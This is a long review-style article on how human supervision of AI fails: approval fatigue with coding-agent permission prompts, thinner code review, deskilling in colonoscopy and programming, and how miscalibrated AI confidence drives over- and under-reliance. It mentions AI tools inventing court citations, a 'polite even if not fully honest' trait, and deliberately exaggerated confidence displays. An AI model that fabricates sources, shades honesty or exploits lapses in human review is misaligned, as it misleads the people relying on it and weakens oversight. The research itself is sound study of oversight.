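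The two rates measure different things, however. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval. If 97% of requests are harmless, a flawless reviewer would reject only 3%. The 3% rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness by itself, and the planted commands are much better evidence.

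Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default, and poor human performance supports that decision. Testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad approval. The 13.6% rate probably doesn't apply to engineers deciding whether to stop a command that could delete their own company's database.

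Older research on computer security makes it plausible that people supervising AI are sometimes inattentive. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and people tend to accept consent boxes that resemble familiar ones.

Even a careful reader may learn little from an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The researchers examined 290 reports of agents' dealings with users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request had not told the user enough, and some cases involved both. Users who learn that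 requests seldom show what a command will do have good reason to stop reading them, even when they are well rested.

Some users therefore avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Those users may still be supervising the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites other measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems, which requires less clicking but brings back the problem of staying vigilant.

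A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

### A firm that doubled its code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that produced far more code with AI but had no obvious increase in problems with that code. An increase would be expected if overloaded reviewers miss more errors. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

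The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share that undid an earlier change, a common sign that something had gone wrong, did not rise, so quality did not appear to have suffered.

Human review had thinned considerably, however:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the AI push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
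| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures seem to reflect a shortage of reviewers' time, which would exist even if none of them felt tired. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. Even at a 21% share, there were about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, which is slightly more per reviewer. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept giving about the same amount of close attention, spread over twice as much code.

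Reviewers did not pay less attention to AI-written code. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar changes in code from 224 organizations. On pull requests that used AI, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines by June 2026 as in early 2024, compared with 46% as many on pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. Because comments declined on both, trust specific to AI output can't fully explain the change.

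The steady rate of reversals at the company is harder to interpret. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much. Defects may also have gone unnoticed, since developers reverse a change only after someone finds a fault in it. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Their data did not cover outages or how hard the code would be to maintain, and a flaw that a hurried reviewer let through might not cause trouble for many months.

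## Loss of the skill needed to catch errors

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time will miss errors they don't know how to recognise. People usually learn to recognise errors by doing the work themselves, and AI takes over much of that work.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation handles mostly routine work, but people still have to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something is probably already wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed. Operators used to keep up their skill by running the plant every day. Automation removes that practice, which makes taking over even harder.

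An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly goes above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching the machine may be a novice again. When the readings swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Their knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since operators learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never get the same practice.

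The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Their operators get less practice than those at a plant where alarms go off all day.

An operator in this position may lack up-to-date knowledge of the plant, may have lost a skill, or may never have had it. The result can be the same missed error, but the cures differ:

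| Loss | An invoice clerk with this problem | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Being out of the loop | Knows the work well, but not what the software did this morning | Time to catch up |
| Decay of a skill | Chose budget codes by hand for ten years, but not for the last two | Practice |
| Never acquiring the skill | Joined after the firm bought the software | Learning the work from the beginning |

### Being out of the loop

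Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine immediately doesn't have that time, so they lack what researchers call situation awareness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* defines as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings.

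Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995 with a navigation task and a computer adviser, using the scale from manual work to full automation described in the background section. When the adviser failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions by themselves. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought it happened mainly because people had switched from actively working something out to passively receiving it.

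Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved performance when the automation worked and tended to reduce workload, but it lowered situation awareness, and it made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once the automation moved from helping people interpret information to selecting actions. For the clerk, that would be the step from software that marks an invoice as unusual to software that recommends rejecting it.

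The value of this exchange depends on how often the system fails. If more automation saves a firm $100 on every normal day but adds $20,000 to the cost of a failure, it saves money overall as long as failures happen less than about once every 200 days.

Using a coding agent can leave people with a weaker understanding of their own code within an hour. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The exception was questions about how the game would behave if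 a piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to a reviewer's work.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code, but they did worse after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version. That adjustment may be biased against the agent, because building an accurate game with only the chatbot took more ability, and a 12-question test of background knowledge can correct for only part of that difference in ability. The questions about the students' own code are therefore stronger evidence.

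### A skill that may have faded

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths in late 2021. The AI ran on some days and not on others, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations unaided. The researchers compared the three months before the change with the three months after it:

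| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

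The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection.

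The patients changed as well. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, which should have made adenomas less common. After adjustment for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the earlier group. But the reason for the examination was not recorded in more than a third of cases, so a different mix of patients can't be fully ruled out as an explanation.

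The results with AI also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Examinations with AI should therefore have found adenomas clearly more often than the earlier unaided ones, but they found them slightly less often. Doctors may have come to search so much less carefully that AI could not make up for it. Or something unrelated to skill, such as a change in patients or workload, may have lowered detection in both kinds of examination.

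Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen might search less actively when working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. If habit is the explanation, detection might recover soon after doctors stop using AI.

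A Norwegian trial looked for lasting effects. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
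| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors also allows for a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. And these doctors hadn't measurably improved while using the AI, so they may have paid it little attention and kept searching as they always had.

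The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because their final phase began, on average, well over a year after their first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI erodes clinical skills and found only the Polish study, so the evidence for skill decay in medicine is still limited.

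### A skill that never forms

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 participants then took a quiz without AI.

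The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a difference that chance would produce about once in 100 times, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most needed to check AI-written code. A likely reason is that people without AI got more practice fixing errors, since they typically ran into three while working, compared with one for the group with AI.

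Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI by how they had used it:

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
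| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who used the AI to understand the task did far better than those who used it to complete it. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code.

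These results don't establish that asking for explanations fully protects learning. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The 12 people in the three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, close to the roughly 66% that the published figures imply for people without AI. But that comparison favors the AI users, because it includes only their high-scoring groups and sets them against everyone who worked without AI. A fair test would randomly assign people to ask for explanations or to ask only for code.

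The participants also earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn Trio. Employees under a tight deadline may be in a similar position. Anthropic, where the researchers did the study, calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced staff may also fail to learn a new tool if AI does the work for them.

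Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap in a later experiment. Students did three C programming exercises with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and 55 of the students were included in the analysis. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the web search group 69%. On questions about the exercises, however, the ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the web search group. Both groups forgot very little in two days, so the students with ChatGPT had apparently learned less to begin with.

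Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study with a different result, in which AI improved Python beginners' coding scores without significantly affecting what they retained, either immediately or a week later. All these experiments used short exercises, whereas people build professional skill over years and have many chances to learn what they missed.

### Why people who can't judge the output accept it

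Losing the skill to find errors makes checking less worthwhile. In the example from the section on complacency, 2% of outputs were wrong and each error cost $500. A check that found 60% of errors was worth its $4 cost because it prevented an expected loss of $6. If the clerk's skill fades until a check finds only 30% of errors, the check prevents an expected loss of only $3, and accepting every output unchecked is cheaper.

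A check by someone without the skill can do harm, as it did when recruiters reviewed the answers of the 85% accurate AI. If the clerk also changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones, at a cost of $500 each, the average check prevents $3 of losses but causes $4.90 of new ones.

The clerk's best policy is then to accept the software's answers, and telling the clerk to be more sceptical would make things worse. The arrangement as a whole still relies too much on the software, because the stakes call for a checker who could find 60% of the errors, and the firm no longer has one.

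The loss can also go unnoticed. If 20 of every 1,000 invoices are wrong, and the clerk who used to correct 12 of them now corrects six, a manager who sees corrections fall by half may conclude that the software has improved and give the clerk even less time for checking. The clerk then gets less practice and finds even fewer errors. Similarly, programmers can miss silent defects because they need some idea of what might be wrong to write a useful test.

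Research supports parts of this cycle, but none of these studies tracked whether workers who lost a skill then accepted more wrong answers. The nearest evidence is the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most often. The experiment compared radiologists with different levels of experience, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's skill declines.

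### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills can be lost without harm. Few accountants could quickly add up a long column of figures by hand, and their clients are no worse off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably handles one part of an examination, doctors practise that part less and can attend to others, such as inspecting blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. In a published response to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive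 conclusions.

The argument holds for a skill that nobody needs to notice or handle the system's failures. If the system is unavailable, stopping work may be enough. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and saw the real difficulty in processes that can't be stopped, such as flying an aircraft. A firm whose invoice software breaks down can usually pay its suppliers a day late, so it doesn't need a clerk who can code 300 invoices by hand that afternoon.

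Being able to stop using a misleading system doesn't help unless someone notices that it is misleading. A clerk can safely forget the numbers of 400 budget codes if the software shows what each one means, but still has to know that a plumber's bill doesn't belong under legal fees and that two bills for the same repair are suspicious. The firm can do without that knowledge if another reliable check catches those errors, or if the errors cost less than keeping someone able to find them.

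The condition is hard to verify when people learned the skill by doing work they have since given up. Someone may know what a normal plumber's bill looks like only because they once typed in hundreds of them. A firm can seem to meet the condition for years while its older clerks still have that knowledge, then stop meeting it when they retire. Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill, and the section on remedies covers the evidence for this.

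## Does misaligned AI cause both over-trust and rejection? The argument premise by premise

A firm that no longer has anyone who can spot errors depends on its software to point them out. Software often does this badly, by attaching high confidence to wrong answers or raising alarms that are mostly false. A workplace system is misaligned, in the sense used here, when its behaviour or signals do not fit what its users need in order to do the task well. Blaming misaligned systems for both over-trust and rejection is attractive, because one repair might then cure both. The argument has four premises:

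1. Many workplace systems do not behave, or signal their reliability, as their users need.
2. Users therefore can't tell good outputs from bad without costly checks.
3. Because they can't, they fall back on one policy for every output, such as accepting everything or ignoring everything.
4. The policy they choose depends on what checks and errors cost them, so some people over-trust a system that others reject.

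### What workers want and what developers would build

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American workers about tasks they knew well, and 197 developers, mostly in software, data and IT jobs, about the same 171 tasks. Both groups rated what an AI system for each task should be like, on five-point scales between opposites such as practical and imaginative. Workers tended to want straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative ones.

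The widest gap was between straightforward and polite, averaging 1.6 points in the sectors where it was significant. The survey described the polite option as being polite "even if that means not being fully honest". This is directly relevant to the first premise, because someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how doubtful the answer is.

The 1.6-point gap comes from ratings that GPT-4o, a language model, produced while imitating workers and developers across 10,131 tasks. In the human ratings alone, the gap was 1.2 points, and the gap on explainable versus fast decisions was slightly larger. Some of any such gap is ordinary disagreement, since two workers rating the same item differed by about one point on average. The survey also measured preferences, and a worker who prefers blunt answers may be no better at judging them.

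### The study of workplace incidents

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used this survey to study whether such mismatches lead to harm. It started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. GPT-5 picked out 286 that involved AI at work and matched 214 of those to at least one of the surveyed tasks.

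For each task in each incident, the model then answered whether the AI showed each trait when the worker needed the opposite, and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. The researchers blamed misalignment if the first answer was yes, the second was no, and the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait.

By this test, traits that workers did not want caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. Some incidents involved several tasks, which gave 378 misaligned task occurrences. The researchers attributed 74% of these to developers' choices, because the surveyed developers had favoured a trait that workers did not want. (The paper's own counts, 293 of 378, give 78%.)

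The study does not compare incidents with uses of AI that went well. If workers would also have found an unwanted trait in 84% of successful uses, the figure would be no evidence of what causes incidents. That is quite possible, because a system could fall short of what a worker wanted on any of twelve scales.

The most common mismatch also comes close to restating that the AI was wrong. In 59% of the misaligned task occurrences, the AI was "basic" when the worker needed it to be "precise". The instructions to GPT-5 define basic as "fast and simple even if less perfect", and precise as highly skilled. Almost any mistake would count as less than perfect, and almost any incident that began with a mistake would not have happened without that mistake. Similarly, the study attributes invented court cases to an "imaginative" AI when lawyers needed a practical one, though a lawyer would more naturally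 call the cases false.

This may also explain why the results are so lopsided. The researchers found no incidents caused by an AI that was too explainable, too warm or too open to challenge. Several of the scales have a trait at one end that sounds like a virtue, and people rarely blame such traits for an accident.

GPT-5 judged causation from news reports, which seldom explain how a system was built or what else went wrong. Two researchers checked its answers on 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them, but they saw each answer before judging it, which may have inclined them to accept it. Even complete agreement would show only that the model's reading of the reports was plausible.

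The evidence against developers is weaker still, because the developers in the survey were people recruited online who said what they would prefer for a task, and they had not built the systems in the incidents. A task occurrence was attributed to developers if their preferences differed from workers' on just one trait, even if the AI had shown several unwanted traits. The results of the two studies also match poorly. Politeness had the widest gap in the survey but accounted for only 0.4% of the misaligned task occurrences. Precision accounted for most of them, yet it was among the four traits on which workers and developers differed least in the human ratings.

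Finally, the study did not measure complacency or fatigue, and a news database is unlikely to contain much disuse of AI. Lawyers who ignore a useful research tool don't make the news the way lawyers who file invented cases do. So the 84% figure can't show that misalignment causes rejection, whatever it shows about harm from AI.

Individual cases are more informative than the percentages. A South African legal team put non-existent case law into an urgent court filing. The citations came from a tool that had supposedly learned from South African precedents, and they looked just like real ones, so the lawyers couldn't tell from the output which to doubt. In another case, Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers dismissed people largely on measures of punctuality, with little human review. Human resources staff in the survey wanted such systems to explain their decisions, but a lack of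 explanations matters less when hardly anyone reviews the decisions. Parasuraman and Riley would call this use of automation abuse.

The first premise has better support from the tests of stated confidence and of the hospital sepsis model, described in earlier sections, which compared a system's signals with what happened. They establish that some systems in use signal their reliability badly, but not how many do.

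### Whether users can tell which outputs are wrong

A useless signal from the system matters less if the user can judge the output directly. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

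When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was about as accurate as chance. Yet the players made few reliance errors. By the researchers' count, they failed to adopt right answers from the AI in 3.9% of cases and gave up right answers of their own in favor of the AI's in 1.7%. They knew the subject and could check each answer against the clues in the question in seconds. The second premise is therefore false for people who can check answers with little effort, whatever the confidence display.

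Even these experts had trouble when an AI teammate repeated their own mistake, and under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Agreement feels like confirmation. Strong teams were especially prone to this error.

People without expertise can sometimes learn to read a misleading signal. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common on a screen. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each of 50 rounds whether they had judged correctly.

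| The AI's confidence was | Correct judgements in rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a probable error | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the undistorted one. Reversed confidence was harder, and 44% of the participants who faced it never learned to use it well. So users can still tell good outputs from bad when an AI is poorly calibrated, provided that the AI's confidence has resolution and they find out quickly how each case turned out.

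The experiment's confidence scores were far better signals than most workers get. An ideal observer could have used them to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time. Participants also got immediate feedback on every case, which is unusual at work. An invoice clerk who accepts a wrong budget code, for example, may not hear about it until the end of the year, if at all.

### Three policies and what they cost

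If neither the system nor their own knowledge lets users tell good outputs from bad, they have three simple policies left. They can accept everything, check everything, or do all the work by hand. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users the same three options.

Suppose an AI tool drafts 100 letters, 10 of them wrong, and writing a letter by hand takes 10 minutes. A check always reveals an error, and the worker then rewrites that letter by hand. In the first office, a check takes 4 minutes and each error that gets through costs 60 minutes to put right:

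- Accepting every draft costs 10 × 60 = 600 minutes.
- Checking every draft costs 100 × 4 = 400 minutes, plus 10 × 10 = 100 to rewrite the wrong ones, or 500 in all.
- Rejecting every draft costs 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes.

Checking everything is best there. Two other offices use the same tool, with the same error rate, but have different costs:

| Office | Minutes per check | Minutes lost per missed error | Accept all | Check all | Reject all |
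|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders already on screen | 4 | 60 | 600 | **500** | 1,000 |
| Orders in another system | 6 | 60 | **600** | 700 | 1,000 |
| Legal letters | 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,100 | **1,000** |

In the second office, each check takes two extra minutes, which is enough to make accepting every draft unchecked the best policy. In the third, checking a draft takes as long as writing the letter and errors are expensive, so it makes sense to abandon the tool even though 90% of its drafts are right.

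Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the minutes a check takes, m the minutes it takes to do one output by hand, and L the minutes lost to a missed error. The average time per output is e × L for accepting, c + e × m for checking and m for rejecting. Checking therefore beats accepting when c < e × (L − m), and beats rejecting when c < (1 − e) × m. In the first two offices, these limits on c are 5 and 9 minutes. If checks take too long to consider, accepting beats rejecting when e × L < m. Here that means accepting everything if a missed error loses less than 100 minutes, and rejecting everything if it loses more.

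A good signal changes the result in all three offices. Suppose the tool flags 20 drafts, including 9 of the 10 with errors. In the first office, checking only the flagged drafts takes 80 minutes, rewriting the wrong ones takes 90, and the missed error adds 60, for a total of 230. The totals for the other offices are 270 and 410. Checking only the flagged drafts would then be the best policy for all three offices, and each total is less than half that of the office's best policy without the flags.

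The flags help because they have resolution. If the tool flagged 20 drafts at random, they would contain about two errors. By checking only those drafts, the first office would spend about 580 minutes in total, more than if it checked every draft.

This arithmetic supports the fourth premise but complicates the conclusion. The second office accepts ten wrong letters and the third throws away 90 good drafts, but neither relies on the tool too much or too little by the definitions used here, because each has chosen the cheapest policy available. The poor signal has made the work more expensive without making anyone's judgement worse. Telling the second office to be more sceptical, or the third to be more trusting, would raise their costs.

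Real over-reliance occurs when a signal misleads people about the error rate. If the tool's displayed confidence leads the legal office to believe that only 5% of drafts are wrong, accepting them all seems to take 600 minutes. It actually takes 1,200, which is 200 more than writing every letter by hand. A signal that makes the error rate look too high can likewise lead to mistaken rejection, but quick checks offer some protection against this. Workers in the first office would have to believe that more than 60% of the drafts were wrong before rejecting them all looked better than checking them.

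### Whether people follow one policy

The third premise describes some people well. In the alarm experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could not verify anything, and most answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some people with high trust in a chatbot accepted its answers unchecked despite having fact-checking tools. Others tried to verify an answer by asking the same chatbot again, which takes effort but adds little evidence.

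Other people accept some AI advice and reject the rest, but gain little from doing so. Participants who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues did this, and their choices separated good advice from bad hardly better than always accepting or always rejecting it would have.

Quiz players came closer to adjusting their reliance sensibly. In another part of the tournament studied by Gor and colleagues, AI teammates could answer questions on their own unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, and the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. They usually muted too late, after the AI had lost them points. One strong team muted too aggressively and missed out on the AI's right answers. Wrong answers carried an immediate, visible penalty, which probably helped teams learn when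 to stop relying on the AI.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports the idea that effort also affects the choice. It proposes that people weigh the effort of working out an answer against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes engaging with the task easier. This would help account for the many explanations that have made no difference, since reading them took as much effort as solving the problem.

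But people who face the same costs also differ in how much they rely on AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users who reported very high trust over-relied the most, and those who reported low trust under-relied the most. The correlations were strong, from 0.50 to 0.78 for over-reliance and from −0.74 to −0.90 for under-reliance, but they relate averages at each level of trust. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust looks like a better predictor than it is. People may also report trust because they have been following the advice. Still, the finding suggests that costs alone do not determine who accepts a system and who rejects it.

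A policy can also be self-sustaining. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* assumes that people who use an answer without checking it learn less from it than people who verify it, and tend to remember the result as better than it was. The model's assumptions are not measurements, but they are plausible, since people who stop checking or using a system also stop learning about it.

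### Overconfident and underconfident AI

The most direct test of the argument, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), held the AI's accuracy constant and changed only its stated confidence. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and people without help were right about 65% of the time.

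The first experiment randomly assigned 126 people to an AI whose confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. After ten practice photographs, they judged 30 more, with no feedback on any of them:

| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse: did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
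| Gain in accuracy from seeing the AI's answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence raised misuse by 13 percentage points and underconfidence raised disuse by 10. Each cut the benefit of the AI by roughly 40%. Because the groups differed only in the confidence they saw, this is good evidence that misstated confidence causes both misuse and disuse. The differences between groups are more informative than the high levels of disuse, which seem to include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change.

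Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, although their behaviour did.

Each system produced only one failure, however, whereas in the argument the same system produces both. A second experiment, with another 126 people, comes closer to testing that. These participants learned before they started whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and received feedback on the ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, misuse was lower than in the first experiment (31.6% compared with 41.3%), but disuse was higher (80.4% compared with 73.2%). The gain in accuracy hardly changed.

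With the same system, knowing about the overconfidence shifted people's errors from accepting too many wrong answers to passing up more right ones. This is the best evidence that a single misaligned system can lead to both over-trust and rejection, though it depends on comparing two separate experiments.

The warning may have contributed to the problem. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took that example literally would have discounted the AI's answers too heavily. Participants had only ten practice photographs to correct that impression, whereas those in *Learning to Trust* had 50 rounds of feedback and adjusted well. Their task was also simpler because they only had to judge the AI and had no answer of their own to defend.

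Li and colleagues called the AI calibrated if its average confidence equalled its average accuracy. An AI could meet that standard without being more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so the experiment is about the general level of confidence and provides little evidence about resolution. Participants were also guessing about photographs with little at stake, which is very different from approving payments.

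### When a miscalibrated display helps

Other experiments, both earlier and later, used different designs, and two of them found that miscalibration can be useful. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice, then adjusted the AI's displayed confidence to improve final decisions. Across four tasks with hundreds of participants, an AI that looked more confident than it should have been could improve people's final answers.

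The result need not conflict with the photograph experiment. If people give good advice too little weight, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did, an exaggerated display can push them closer to the right weight. Raising every score by ten points, regardless of how people respond, could just as easily push them past it. Exaggeration also works only if users don't know about it, and a firm would find it hard to defend keeping this from them when an exaggerated score led someone to a serious error.

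*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) looked at what people learn from an AI's confidence. Its 300 participants estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Between a training phase and a test, they practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts.

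In the final test, without the AI, only the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Their calibration error fell by about a third. They had begun by giving far too many answers near 0% or 100%, and they seem to have learned from the cautious display to give less extreme ones. A calibrated display for a system that is right 94% of the time nearly always shows probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so it is a poor model for a novice who is right about 70% of the time. All three groups improved slightly in accuracy, with no clear difference between them.

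This experiment did not measure reliance, because participants took the test without the AI. But it shows why misalignment differs from miscalibration. If misalignment means a poor fit with what users need, the overcautious display was better aligned for people learning to judge for themselves. The same display could have encouraged people to overrule a system far more accurate than they were if they were deciding whether to accept its verdict on a patient.

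### Accurate, well-calibrated systems also go unchecked

The main objection to the argument is that people also check too little when a system works well. In the 1993 flight simulation, people using automation with constant reliability missed most of its failures when they had other tasks to do. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application. A misleading confidence score isn't needed to explain either result.

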